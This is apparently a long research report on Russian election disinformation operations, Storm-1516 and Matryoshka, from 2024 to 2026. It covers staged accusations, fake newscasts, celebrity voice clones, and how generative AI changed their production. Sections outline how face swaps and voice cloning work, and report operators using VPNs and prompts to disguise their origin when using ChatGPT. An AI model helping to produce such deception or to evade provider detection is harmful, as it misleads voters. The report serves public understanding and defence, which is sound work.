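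Storm-1516 and Matryoshka already used different methods in the last days of the 2024 campaign, when both made videos about election fraud. Storm-1516 staged scenes, including one in which two supposed Haitian immigrants said they would vote illegally for Kamala Harris in Georgia, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*. The videos in Matryoshka's style instead imitated authoritative sources, as in the fake MSNBC story that attributed invented words to the head of the FBI.

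In 2026 the formats used by Storm-1516 and Matryoshka became more similar, which made the two operations easier to confuse. Storm-1516's false newscast about Sherrod Brown differed from Matryoshka's clips mainly in imitating a local station instead of a national or international brand. Gordon first links the celebrity videos to Storm-1516, quoting Yuliia Dukach, an analyst at the private intelligence company Molfar, but later reports that Bloomberg attributed the accounts to Matryoshka. Dukach may have been speaking about Russian deepfakes in general. Bot Blocker's evidence concerned the accounts that posted the celebrity clips, which distinguish the operations more reliably than a format either can copy.

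## The same tactics in earlier American and European elections

In 2016, before Russian operators began staging witnesses, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a "troll factory" in St Petersburg, posed as American voters on social media to stir up quarrels in particular communities. Tuquero (2024) reported in a PolitiFact article, *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day*, that Linvill said Russians did much the same in 2020.

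A troll of this kind needs time to win a community's trust, while Storm-1516 needs only an accusation and someone with an audience to repeat it. Linvill sees Storm-1516's approach as a return to an older method. In 1983 an Indian newspaper that the KGB had created printed a fake letter blaming AIDS on a research facility in Maryland, so that the story seemed to come from India. With digital tools, Linvill said, "a handful of people" can now do the whole job in a couple of days.

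Some of the people involved may also be the same. YAC News reports that Storm-1516 grew out of the Internet Research Agency and took on some of its staff after the agency's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in August 2023. Prigozhin also founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that publishes false stories and shares many promoters with Storm-1516.

Only a small campaign targeted the 2022 midterms. *Same Schmitz, Different Day*, a Graphika report by Ronzaud, Stubbs and Williams, described suspected Russian actors who posted political cartoons for far-right audiences. The cartoons attacked Democratic candidates in Pennsylvania, Georgia, New York and Ohio, and gained minimal traction. Earlier cartoons from the same campaign had drawn considerable engagement from real communities, so the format could work. But a cartoon is plainly an opinion and gives people who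 already dislike a candidate no new claims to share, unlike the fakes of 2024 and 2026, which looked like news.

### The false accusation against Tim Walz

In October 2024 an X account posted screenshots of supposed documents alleging that Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and Harris's running mate, had had "an inappropriate relationship with a minor" while he was a public school teacher. Days later a video appeared in which a man claiming to be a former pupil accused Walz of sexual abuse. Tuquero wrote that the man appeared to be an actor, and PolitiFact gave the claim its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire". The operators had used the name of a real former student at Walz's school, who told *The Washington Post* that month that he was not the man in the video.

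Viewers who had already seen screenshots of the documents could take the witness's video as confirmation. In Texas two years later, the operators seem to have skipped the documents and started with the former pupil.

US intelligence officials attributed the material about Walz to Russia on October 22, 2024, two weeks before the vote. In their election update that day, they also predicted that foreign actors would keep trying to discredit American democracy until the inauguration.

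Storm-1516 used the theme again in Hungary in February 2026, against Gábor Iványi, a Methodist pastor and critic of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. According to Telex's *Russian-backed smear campaign launched against Orbán critic Methodist pastor* (2026), a website falsely reported that 15 former students had accused Iványi of sexual abuse. The article also called Iványi the "spiritual leader" of Péter Magyar, who led the opposition. It cited no sources, and its Hungarian read like a poor translation.

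In both American cases, the operators attributed the accusation to a real former student whose identity they had stolen. They used only an unsourced article against Iványi.

### Torn ballots and a voter with several licences

In late October 2024, a video on social media showed someone opening fake mail ballots and ripping up those marked for Trump. It appeared to have been filmed in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, a swing state.

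A day after the video emerged, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps protect election systems, disputed it in a joint statement. About a week later, on November 1, they issued another joint statement disputing a video in which a man who claimed to be from Haiti said he would vote for Harris many times in Georgia, using several driving licences.

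The Haitian video also produced the best evidence of how Storm-1516 pays influencers. An X account called AlphaFox shared it first. Its owner, an American living in Massachusetts, told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, had paid him $100 for the post and had paid him about ten times before. The owner had not checked the video's claims. Linvill and a Clemson colleague, Patrick Warren, found that Boikov is a prominent distributor of Storm-1516's stories.

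One man's admission shows how cheap such posts can be, but not that the large accounts in the Talarico case took money.

On election day, November 5, the operators released a video claiming that two Harris supporters had assaulted a Trump voter at a polling place in Wisconsin. CBS News reported that X suspended several accounts that had shared Storm-1516's videos, but X did not confirm why.

Linvill praised the agencies for identifying the fakes "quickly and directly", but Tuquero noted that such videos still thrived on X after the government had exposed them. Linvill thought that all of Russia's work in the final days was meant to cast doubt on the result if Trump lost, and corrections might not have stopped the videos from doing so. Because Trump won, it is unknown how many of his supporters would have cited the torn ballots to dispute a loss.

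### The bomb threats

On election day in 2024, bomb threats briefly stopped voting at two polling places in Georgia. The state's top election official, Brad Raffensperger, said the threats were "of Russian origin". The FBI reported that threats in several states had come from Russian email domains and that none was credible.

An email domain shows which service the sender used, and people outside Russia can open accounts with Russian providers. The FBI's statement is therefore weaker evidence of a Russian state operation than the evidence behind the video attributions. Tuquero does not link the threats to Storm-1516 or Matryoshka.

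Unlike the videos, the threats made voters wait while officials checked that the buildings were safe. The threats came closer to election interference in the strict sense, but Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said that malicious activity had no material effect on the security or integrity of election infrastructure.

### Germany in 2025

According to YAC News, VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025, of which 35 targeted Ukraine's leaders and about 20 targeted elections in Europe and the United States.

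One of those elections was Germany's in February 2025, called after the governing coalition collapsed the previous November. Soon after the collapse, the operators had registered more than a hundred fake news sites with German names. Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari found in *Storm-1516 and R-FBI* that the operators mainly attacked the Greens and the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU), which both firmly supported Ukraine. Storm-1516 spread a false abuse accusation against Robert Habeck, the Greens' leading candidate, and the Foundation to Battle Injustice made one against Friedrich Merz of the CDU, now the chancellor.

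German-speaking influencers and pseudonymous accounts picked up the stories early, as English-speaking ones had in the United States. Smirnova and colleagues could not determine from public sources whether anyone had paid them. Telegram channels and groups then posted links to the fake sites 692 times, in messages with a total of 4.7 million views. Of those posts, 228 linked to the article about Habeck.

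Four TikTok videos got a combined 3.9 million views. The account that posted them usually got few views on its other videos, so someone may have bought or automated some of these views.

The operation also reached an elected politician. Stephan Protschka, a member of parliament for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), shared the Foundation's false claim that the Greens and Ukraine were recruiting migrants and young people to commit crimes and blame them on the AfD. Facebook users shared his post only 230 times, but his position gave the story an authority that the fake sites lacked.

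Just before the German vote, Storm-1516 spread fake claims about ballots, as it had in Pennsylvania. VSquare, an investigative outlet, described a two-minute video on X that appeared to show someone destroying ballots cast for the AfD, supposedly in Hamburg. Another fake claimed that officials in Leipzig had left the AfD off the ballot, according to an AFP story in The Moscow Times (2025). In Bucks County the supposed victims had been Trump's voters, so in both countries the operators told voters of the party they favoured that someone was stealing its votes.

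Germany's interior ministry warned the public about the videos on February 21, two days before the election, and said there were signs of a link to Storm-1516, according to Dawn's *Germany warns of Russian disinformation targeting election* (2025). In December the government summoned the Russian ambassador and said it was now certain that Russia had tried to influence the election through Storm-1516, according to Connor's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks* (2025). The Russian embassy called the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd".

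False claims about the German vote drew millions of views, according to CeMAS, a German research centre that studies extremism and conspiracy theories. That figure includes claims invented by Germans, so Storm-1516 was not behind all of them.

### Moldova in 2025

Moldova, a small country between Romania and Ukraine, elected a parliament on September 28, 2025. The operators targeted President Maia Sandu and the pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS). *Still marching on(line)*, by Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues, listed 17 false stories from June to September and attributed 12 to Storm-1516 and five to the Foundation.

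The operators built websites around single stories. EU Files, which posed as a news site, published about 200 articles within a week. All but one appeared to be real news rewritten, probably by AI. The exception was an invented report that PAS had sold off Moldova's electricity in return for a €15 million donation. At least 30 accounts on X spread it within hours, and a day later the site stopped publishing. Other sites imitated *OK!* magazine and PAS's campaign page. In their copy of the campaign page, the operators added promises to raise taxes and the retirement age.

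In a video from August, a woman presented as an election worker in the capital, Chisinau, held up ballots already marked for PAS and said she was acting on the government's orders. In September the operators falsely claimed that Moldovans in the United States had received postal ballots that omitted two opposition parties. They had told nearly the same story about Leipzig.

At least 19 accounts posted the Chisinau video, including one that presented itself as an Ivanka Trump fan page. Its post had 2.4 million views, but across all the accounts the video drew only a few hundred reposts and about 10,000 likes. The X posts that Nazari and colleagues examined from across the campaign had roughly 45 million views, while Moldova has fewer than three million people.

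Much of that audience cannot have been Moldovan, and the operators may not have wanted it to be. The woman spoke Romanian, but the subtitles and posts were in English. Nazari and colleagues concluded that the campaign was partly aimed at Western conservatives, especially Trump's supporters, to weaken foreign support for Moldova. Inside Moldova, the operators used eight Romanian-language sites.

The Journal of Democracy reported that PAS still won an outright majority. The result does not show whether the campaign reduced the party's vote.

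### Hungary in 2026

Russia had more to lose in Hungary. Orbán had repeatedly obstructed European support for Ukraine, and his party, Fidesz, faced a serious challenge from Magyar's Tisza party in the election of April 12, 2026. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) documented how Storm-1516 attacked Magyar with fabricated news outlets, influencers who were probably paid, and networks of false accounts. The researchers identified 11 false stories, according to Defense One's *Orbán’s loss won’t stop Russian influence campaigns, but it shows they’re beatable* (2026).

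Several of these imitated broadcasters, as did the false newscasts about Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson six months later. Euronews, a European news channel, reported that the operators had copied its website and put a real journalist's name on an article in which Magyar supposedly called Trump a "senile grandpa" (Euronews, 2026). A video with the channel's branding repeated the claim. Paternoster (2026), in *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections*, also described a false Sky News report that Magyar had pulled out of the race, and a video, attributed to an invented investigative centre, that accused him of diverting $16.7 million in European aid.

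The distribution was partly new. Clemson's researchers found 36 TikTok accounts, each with 10,000 to 80,000 followers, that had posted only marketing material until January 2026 and then switched to politics. The operators, or someone working for them, could use these accounts to reach an existing audience without recruiting a known influencer.

They also bought advertisements, including two on Facebook that claimed Magyar would bring back conscription, though his party's manifesto ruled it out. A page listed as a beauty salon placed the two ads, which reached more than 20,000 people in Hungary, most over 50. Fidesz was making the same claim in its campaign, although Paternoster found no evidence that the party was behind the ads. The Russian story therefore reinforced a belief that many Fidesz voters already held, which is how Linvill thinks the operation works.

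*The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief from the European Digital Media Observatory, examined three other Storm-1516 stories, including the one about Iványi. Facebook ads for two of them reached around 100,000 users, but none of the three got into the mainstream media. Fidesz and its allies spread far more disinformation than the Russians did. One group close to the party got millions of views for its AI videos.

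Matryoshka did worse. Its videos were in English and had no audience in Hungary. Euronews reported that one clip, under the name of the French newspaper *Le Monde*, claimed a Ukrainian artist had been poisoning Hungarian dogs. Most of the network's posts on X showed about 100,000 views, but Bot Blocker told the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz that the views were most likely artificial.

Defense One reported that US Vice President JD Vance, who campaigned for Orbán, repeated a false claim from Matryoshka that Ukraine was the country interfering in the election. Vance may not have got the claim from the bots, because Orbán's government was accusing Ukraine of various plots at the time.

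On March 10, Magyar had warned his Facebook followers to expect a smear campaign by Fidesz and Russian services, mainly on TikTok. He said the tactic had already been tested in Moldova. Tisza then won a majority large enough to change the constitution (Global Voices, 2026). There is no way to separate the effect of Magyar's warning from everything else that turned voters against a government in power for 16 years.

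### German state elections and the first celebrity clips

The nearest precedent for the American celebrity videos began ten days before them, on September 1, 2026, when Matryoshka launched a campaign called #StopMerzToday ahead of several German state and local elections. Maristany de las Casas (2026), in *An old dog with no new tricks*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, explains how its operators made the celebrity clips. They took real footage of Sarah Jessica Parker, Mike Tyson and others from Cameo, a site where fans pay celebrities for personal video messages. After a few seconds, they cut to stock footage while an AI imitation of the celebrity's voice urged Germans not to vote for the CDU.

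Parker then appeared in the American series of September 11 and 12, with CNN's logo and with the Democrats in place of the CDU. The operators had already recycled a clip of the actor James Marsters, using it first to oppose weapons for Ukraine and then in Germany with a hashtag calling for the country's division.

Maristany de las Casas counted 269 Matryoshka posts about the German elections published on X between June 24 and September 1. They attacked the CDU, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Left and the Free Democrats, but never the AfD or the BSW, two parties that want closer ties with Russia. Posts falsely accused individual candidates of corruption, abuse and drug use. One account made four unrelated accusations against the same local politician in three weeks.

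The operators were often careless, misspelling names and putting candidates in the wrong parties. Although they mostly imitated German outlets, only seven of the 269 posts were in German. That language mismatch disappears in an American election, because readers expect CNN to publish in English.

The posts spread mainly through Matryoshka's own accounts, which tagged many news organisations. One post went from nine views to 114,600 within minutes. Another, on a profile with two followers, had 110,200 views and no comments. Maristany de las Casas concluded that few real people were responding.

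Claims of ballot fraud appeared again in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern German state where the AfD won decisively in September. Eurovision News Spotlight, a fact-checking network of public broadcasters, reported on a staged video that purported to show election workers destroying AfD ballots. Other clips, with the logos of the BBC and German broadcasters, accused the CDU of registering fake ballots under the names of Nazi soldiers. Julia Smirnova of CeMAS attributed the clips with logos to Matryoshka and called their reach "mostly inauthentic". The network's article treats Matryoshka and Storm-1516 as one operation, so it does not reliably show who made the staged ballot video.

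### France and Linvill's half a dozen countries

Matryoshka had begun to target France's 2027 presidential election by early September 2026, according to Maristany de las Casas, who gave no count of posts. NPR also listed France among the countries whose elections the same Russian operations had targeted in 2026. Neither account describes a particular fake, how it spread or its audience, so the French case supports the claim that the operations moved between countries but does not show which tactics they reused.

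France was already a frequent target of foreign information manipulation in 2025. The European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents worldwide that year, with France second to Ukraine and ahead of Moldova and Germany, according to the Social Science Research Council. The service attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia.

Linvill told NPR on October 23 that the Russians had run their playbook "in half a dozen other countries in the past six months throughout Europe," a period that began in late April. Germany is clearly one of those countries, and so is France, on the evidence just described. Armenia is another, if it counts as part of Europe. It voted in June, Linvill had named it in April as the next target, and Maristany de las Casas found that Matryoshka's campaign in Germany reused narratives from its Armenian one.

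Hungary's election was 11 days too early to fit the timeframe the researcher gave, a minor discrepancy for a radio interview. Moldova's was more than a year before the interview. DFRLab reported in June that Kremlin-aligned actors had spread claims of EU interference ahead of elections in Bulgaria, but those actors may have had no connection to Storm-1516 or Matryoshka.

A generous count therefore reaches five. Linvill's team may also know of campaigns it has not published, and the Russians attack politicians between elections too. "Half a dozen" is plausible, but the public record firmly supports only about half that number. Linvill's wider point, that the United States was "just the next in line", is better supported. The operators had tried nearly every tactic in the table below on other voters first, some only weeks earlier.

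### Where each tactic of 2026 had appeared before

| Tactic in the 2026 midterms | Earlier American use | Earlier European use |
|---|---|---|
| False abuse accusation from a supposed former pupil (Talarico) | Video and supposed documents about Walz, 2024 | Article about Iványi, Hungary, 2026; a similar accusation, without pupils, against Habeck, Germany, 2025 |
| False newscast in a broadcaster's name (Brown) | Article from an invented San Francisco outlet about Harris, 2024 | Fake Euronews and Sky News reports about Magyar, Hungary, 2026 |
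| Celebrity with an altered voice attacking a party (Parker and others) | None among the cases described here | Parker and Tyson against the CDU, Germany, September 2026 |
| Short clip under a national or international outlet's logo (CNN, *The New York Times*) | Fake MSNBC story quoting the FBI director, 2024 | Fake *Le Monde* clip, Hungary, 2026; fake BBC and German broadcasters' clips, Germany, 2026 |
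| Invented corruption story about a candidate | None among the cases described here | €15 million donation to PAS, Moldova, 2025; $16.7 million in aid, Hungary, 2026 |
| Large accounts repeating a claim from an obscure source | AlphaFox, paid $100 to post the Haitian video, 2024 | German-speaking influencers, 2025; fan pages and false news accounts, Moldova, 2025 |
| Messages telling voters not to trust the voting process | Torn ballots in Bucks County and the Haitian voter, 2024 | Hamburg and Leipzig ballots, Germany, 2025; pre-marked ballots, Moldova, 2025 |

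## What generative AI changed in the making of the fakes

Russian operators were forging documents and inventing witnesses long before generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large numbers of examples. The software has mainly reduced the work each fake takes, and in a few cases it has let the operators make fakes they could not have made before.

The Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign gives a rough idea of the work involved without AI. At its height, the agency's team of 400 people published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half pieces per person per week, counting short items such as tweets and comments as well as blogs and memes.

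### Hired actors and swapped faces

A staged accusation used to need someone willing to lie on camera. Actors cost money, and an analyst who recognises the same face in two videos can connect them. An actor also struggles to pass as a real person whose photographs are online. When Storm-1516 used the name of a real former student to accuse Tim Walz in 2024, anyone who knew the student could see that the man on screen was someone else.

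Face swapping reduces both problems. In each frame of a video, the program finds the actor's face and measures which way the head points, how far the mouth is open, and where the eyes are looking. It then draws another person's face in the same position and lighting and blends it over the original. It can do this because developers trained it on many faces, which lets it represent a person's identity separately from their expression. Early programs needed hundreds of pictures of the person being copied. Newer ones can work from a few, so a private individual with an ordinary social media account can now be a target as easily as a film star.

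A face swap changes only the face. The body, hands and room still come from the footage of the actor, as does the voice unless the operators replace it separately. The operators therefore still have to pay an actor, although the swap hides who that person is.

Storm-1516 was still using actors in the spring of 2026. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation from late April that described actors posing as whistle-blowers. According to Meduza, the same investigation found that the operators processed both the sound and the picture with AI.

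### Real footage with a new voice

To fake a recording of a celebrity, a forger once had to hire an impressionist or splice together genuine recordings, and splicing limited the script to words the celebrity had already spoken. A voice-cloning program can use a short sample of someone's speech to produce sentences the person never said, in something close to their voice. Developers train the program on recordings of many speakers until it can separate the words from the qualities that make a voice recognisable, such as pitch, accent and rhythm.

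When a forger adds a cloned voice to a video, the speaker's lips don't match the new audio. The forger can use another program to redraw the mouth in each frame. A simpler option is to stop showing the mouth, as Matryoshka's operators did in their German clips by cutting to stock footage.

In October 2024, Recorded Future's *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* described the network using AI-generated voiceovers. According to EEAS (2026), the European Union diplomatic service's yearly report on foreign information manipulation, both Matryoshka and Storm-1516 moved in 2025 from generic voiceovers to cloning, which imitates a particular person's voice. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* described a video in which a cloned voice made a woman in real footage appear to be discussing the German elections.

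Ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics, Matryoshka had already promoted "Olympics Has Fallen", an AI-generated film that imitated Tom Cruise and attacked the International Olympic Committee, according to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025). The American clips of September 2026, for which the operators cloned Sarah Jessica Parker's voice according to Shalev, used the same method to imitate several actors at once. One program can imitate both Parker and Christopher Lloyd, which a single human impressionist probably couldn't do.

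The false newscast about Sherrod Brown, which the deepfake specialist Hany Farid called "a fairly low-tech fake", also used a synthetic voice. It switched from the anchor's real words to artificial speech so early that viewers unfamiliar with the anchor's voice had almost nothing to compare it with. The makers needed at most five days to adapt the real broadcast.

A skilled editor with a voice actor could have made much the same clip ten years ago. AI made the voice cheaper to produce, and the operators didn't have to find an American newsreader willing to take part.

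### How much of the Talarico video was acted

Experts agree that the makers of the Talarico videos used AI, but they describe the result differently. Farid told the Associated Press, in a story carried by MPR News, that the Talarico video was likely generated by AI. NPR reported that Graphika thought both clips were likely created using AI. Linvill said in the same NPR story that real actors with swapped faces are a hallmark of Storm-1516. The AP's own reporters were more cautious, describing only "some AI manipulation".

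The makers of a generated video may not have filmed anyone, because a program can animate a still photograph to match a soundtrack or produce the entire scene. A face swap does require footage of a person speaking, whose face the software then replaces.

Linvill's remark may not contradict the others, because it was about the operation's usual practice. NPR did not quote a specific finding from Linvill on how these two clips were made. Storm-1516 could have used actors for years but not in these clips.

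The visible flaws point towards a generated video rather than a face swapped onto footage of an actor. Besides the oddly still body and background, Lead Stories noted artificial blinking and eye movements and a synthetic, monotone voice. An actor shifts, breathes and gestures while talking, and a face swap keeps those movements, whereas a program that animates a photograph often moves little besides the face. However, a nervous amateur actor told to sit still might look much the same. The former pupil's guess about his Facebook pictures fits an animated photograph well, but a face swap would also have needed pictures of him.

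Lead Stories also ran both clips through a commercial detector made by the company Hive, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. These scores measure the detector's confidence that a generator was involved, not how much of the picture it made, so footage of a real actor with a swapped face could also score high. The scores are therefore good evidence that the clips are fake, but they don't help much in determining whether an actor took part.

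If there was no actor, the operation has removed a person whom investigators could trace. Linvill's team learned about the West African migrants hired in St Petersburg because there were real people to find. With a generated speaker, analysts have only the accounts and the files to examine. Two clips are too few to show that Storm-1516 has changed its method. The safest reading is that AI produced most of what viewers saw and heard, and that it remains unclear what part, if any, an actor played.

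### Articles, translations and pictures

A fake news site needs more than one article, because a visitor who finds only one will be suspicious. Operators used to fill the rest of the site by hiring writers or copying other outlets word for word. Large language models, the text generators behind products such as ChatGPT, can reword a real article in seconds.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that the operators of CopyCop, the network of sites that hosts many of Storm-1516's stories, routinely take political articles from mainstream outlets and use language models to translate and edit them. The network set up more than 200 websites in 2025, some posing as media or political organisations in the United States, France and Canada. Several published nearly identical headlines on the same subject. Sometimes the operators left their instructions to the model in the published article, which suggests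 that nobody was reading the text before it went out.

Most of these articles are there to make the site look normal around the one story that matters, as on the EU Files site in Moldova. Mediocre text is good enough for this purpose.

Operators use image generators to make logos, profile pictures and illustrations for sites and accounts that would otherwise look empty. They also use generated images as propaganda. During Germany's 2025 election campaign, according to the EEAS, Russian accounts shared AI images of German landscapes full of chaos and crime to discredit one party and help its opponents.

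The record on translation is mixed, though language models ought to help most there, since a Russian operator can now write passable English, German or Romanian without knowing any of them. Matryoshka published hardly any of its posts about the German elections in German, and Storm-1516's Hungarian article about Gábor Iványi was clumsily written. These operators either did not use good tools or did not check the results, which is hard to do without knowing the language.

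Forged documents have a similar weakness. One Storm-1516 video falsely claimed that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had bought a Bugatti for €4.5 million. The invoice shown as proof contained a misspelling, according to *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Big Take podcast, but the video still went viral.

### What OpenAI learned from its own users

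Outside researchers have to infer the use of AI from finished fakes, but a company that runs a model can see what people asked it for. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published two cases that involved Russian users.

On August 25, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. They mostly asked for English comments to post on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic hints that they were Russian.

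One of them also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what the channels were doing. Using AI for routine office work like these summaries may save an operation as much time as using it to generate propaganda, though outsiders would never see it.

The institute's website relied on older methods. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles attributed to experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One apparently machine-translated article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". Although the operators had access to ChatGPT, their Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

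The other case dates from February. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) linked a group of accounts to Rybar, a Russian network with channels on Telegram and elsewhere. The users translated and wrote posts for Rybar's own accounts, and also produced batches of short comments that appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to be from different parts of the world. UNITED24 Media reported that the posts were in Russian, English and Spanish. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI blocks Kremlin-linked propaganda network using ChatGPT* (2026), the group also used Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

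Neither case involves Storm-1516 or Matryoshka, so they show how Russian operators use a chatbot but not how the Talarico or Parker videos were made. OpenAI also sees only part of what its users do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation, which the company calls "Stop News", that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that the operation then posted videos to YouTube that were made with those tools.

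Banning such users slows them down, but they can switch to other tools. In one case from the February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

### Whether the operations produced more

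In the broadest count, the EU's diplomatic service found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27%. It had found AI in 41 incidents the year before.

The figure does not measure how much AI Russia uses, because the service left 65% of the incidents unattributed and warns that its sample is neither exhaustive nor representative. Its analysts could count only the AI they noticed, and a well-translated post leaves no visible sign, so the true share may be higher. Analysts who have learned to look for AI will also find more of it, which could exaggerate the growth, but an increase this large is hard to explain by better detection alone. The analysts found no AI in nearly three quarters of the incidents.

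The most direct evidence on Storm-1516 itself comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters linked nearly 200 posts to the operation. Bloomberg also reported, in its Big Take episode of May 13, 2026, that the volume doubled in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. The election calendar alone probably does not explain the rise, since Germany voted in the earlier quarter and Hungary was about to vote in the later one.

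VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025, and Bloomberg found more than 190 fabricated stories up to late April 2026. This comparison also suggests that output increased. If both were counting the same kind of thing, Storm-1516 went from releasing about four stories a month to about nine a month in the 13 months after March 2025. But they may well have counted different things, and neither figure shows that AI caused the increase. The operation could also have received more money or hired more people.

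Matryoshka's output has also been large. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates disinformation, and the research organisation Reset Tech collected nearly 600 different fakes and more than 700 emails to newsrooms and fact-checkers after September 2024, according to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*. The fakes misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. CheckFirst says the material was often AI-generated or deceptively edited, but this does not show how much of it would have existed without AI.

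*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of any study to isolating the effect of generative AI. It examined DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after its operators adopted AI tools. The BBC and Clemson's Media Forensics Hub had exposed the site in December 2023, and it has also carried Storm-1516's stories. The team analysed nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The range of subjects also changed.

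Wack and colleagues then ran a survey experiment in which people judged articles from both periods. The AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. This finding matters because a site could easily double its output by publishing poor articles. But because the study compared one site with its own past, it cannot rule out that something else, such as a bigger budget, changed at the same time.

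*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the American technology company Two Six Technologies, found the opposite trend. It trained machine learning models to identify inauthentic pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and compared their behaviour in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The accounts halved their posting over that time. Among the pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages they used rose from two to six. More of them also stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would.

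Two Six concluded that the operators were using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more of them. That is plausible, but the analysts observed images and languages, not the tools used to produce them, and said only that the operators probably used AI for translation. On average, 86% of the accounts their models flagged were flagged correctly, and the models found 83% of the accounts they should have flagged.

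Two Six's count conflicts with the others less than it appears to, because it left out burner accounts, which exist to spread one story, and accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia or Ukraine. The account that posted the Talarico videos was effectively a burner. An operation can make more fakes while posting less from its long-lived accounts, and X's efforts to detect bots give operators a good reason to do so.

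Two Six found between 5,000 and 11,000 active pro-Russian accounts in each of the three years, with no major increase, and saw old accounts being put to new uses. These findings count against Gordon's stronger claim that most Kremlin bots are now nothing more than AI chatbots, which Russia creates by the thousands. Two Six's analysts thought the operators might lack the skill to have AI agents open accounts, or that X might be blocking them.

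### Whether the fakes got better

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would bring more actors into influence operations and make campaigns larger and their messages more credible. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy checked the prediction against operations that Graphika and others had documented by November 2025, most of them Russian or Chinese. They found that production had become faster and larger, but quality had not improved. The fakes had bad grammar, stiff presenters and profile pictures that still carried the image generator's watermark, and they drew little response from real users.

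Technology companies had reached a similar view of the 2024 elections. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said the feared wave of deepfakes had not materialised in a significant way.

Exposed operations are an unreliable guide to the quality of fakes because bad fakes are easier to expose, and convincing ones may never be exposed at all. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy accept that sophisticated state campaigns still exist, and their conclusion is safest as a description of how the typical operator uses AI.

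The technology has also improved since then. Bloomberg's reporters said in May 2026 that AI fakes had become much harder to spot within a year, though they could still point to heads that did not move with the body and lips that skipped. Graphika also listed harder detection among the effects of AI after watching elections in Bangladesh and Colombia and a vote among Tibetan exiles in early 2026, though those cases did not involve Russia.

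The EU's diplomatic service called AI videos that impersonate people increasingly credible, but the same report said average viewers could easily identify the videos of Storm-1516 and Matryoshka as fake. The second judgement may be too confident, because people who study fakes for a living know what to look for, while someone scrolling past a clip on a phone has no reason to check it.

Matryoshka's celebrity clips from 2026 fit the account in *Cheap Tricks* well. The operators made scores of them from a few scripts, and hardly anyone responded, even though the voices were probably better than a synthetic narrator's in 2024.

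The Talarico videos looked so poor that the man they imitated dismissed them as bad AI, yet one had roughly 857,000 views within a day, after accounts with large followings shared it. OpenAI saw the same pattern on a smaller scale in the Rybar case, where some posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same AI-generated batch got almost none. Its investigators thought the popularity of the posting account was a more likely explanation for the difference than the use of AI.

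A recent Canadian case also shows that AI-made videos can draw many views. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used real influencers' faces, with AI voices and redrawn lips, to deliver scripts about the trade war between Canada and the United States. The accounts had posted 3,201 videos since August 7, about 33 a day, and drawn 22.1 million views. Steel concludes that the operators are almost certainly outside North America but does not identify them as Russian.

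Graphika documented the poor quality of the fakes, but a fake's quality is a weak guide to how far it will spread. Storm-1516's operators seem to put their effort into choosing the accusation and getting it to large accounts, and they may need only a rough video.

The most consequential use of AI in the midterm fakes may have been to copy a private person. The operators used only a former student's name against Walz, but they used both a name and a face against Talarico. They could not have copied the face just by hiring more staff or spending more on actors.

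## How the posts were traced to Russia and who warned voters

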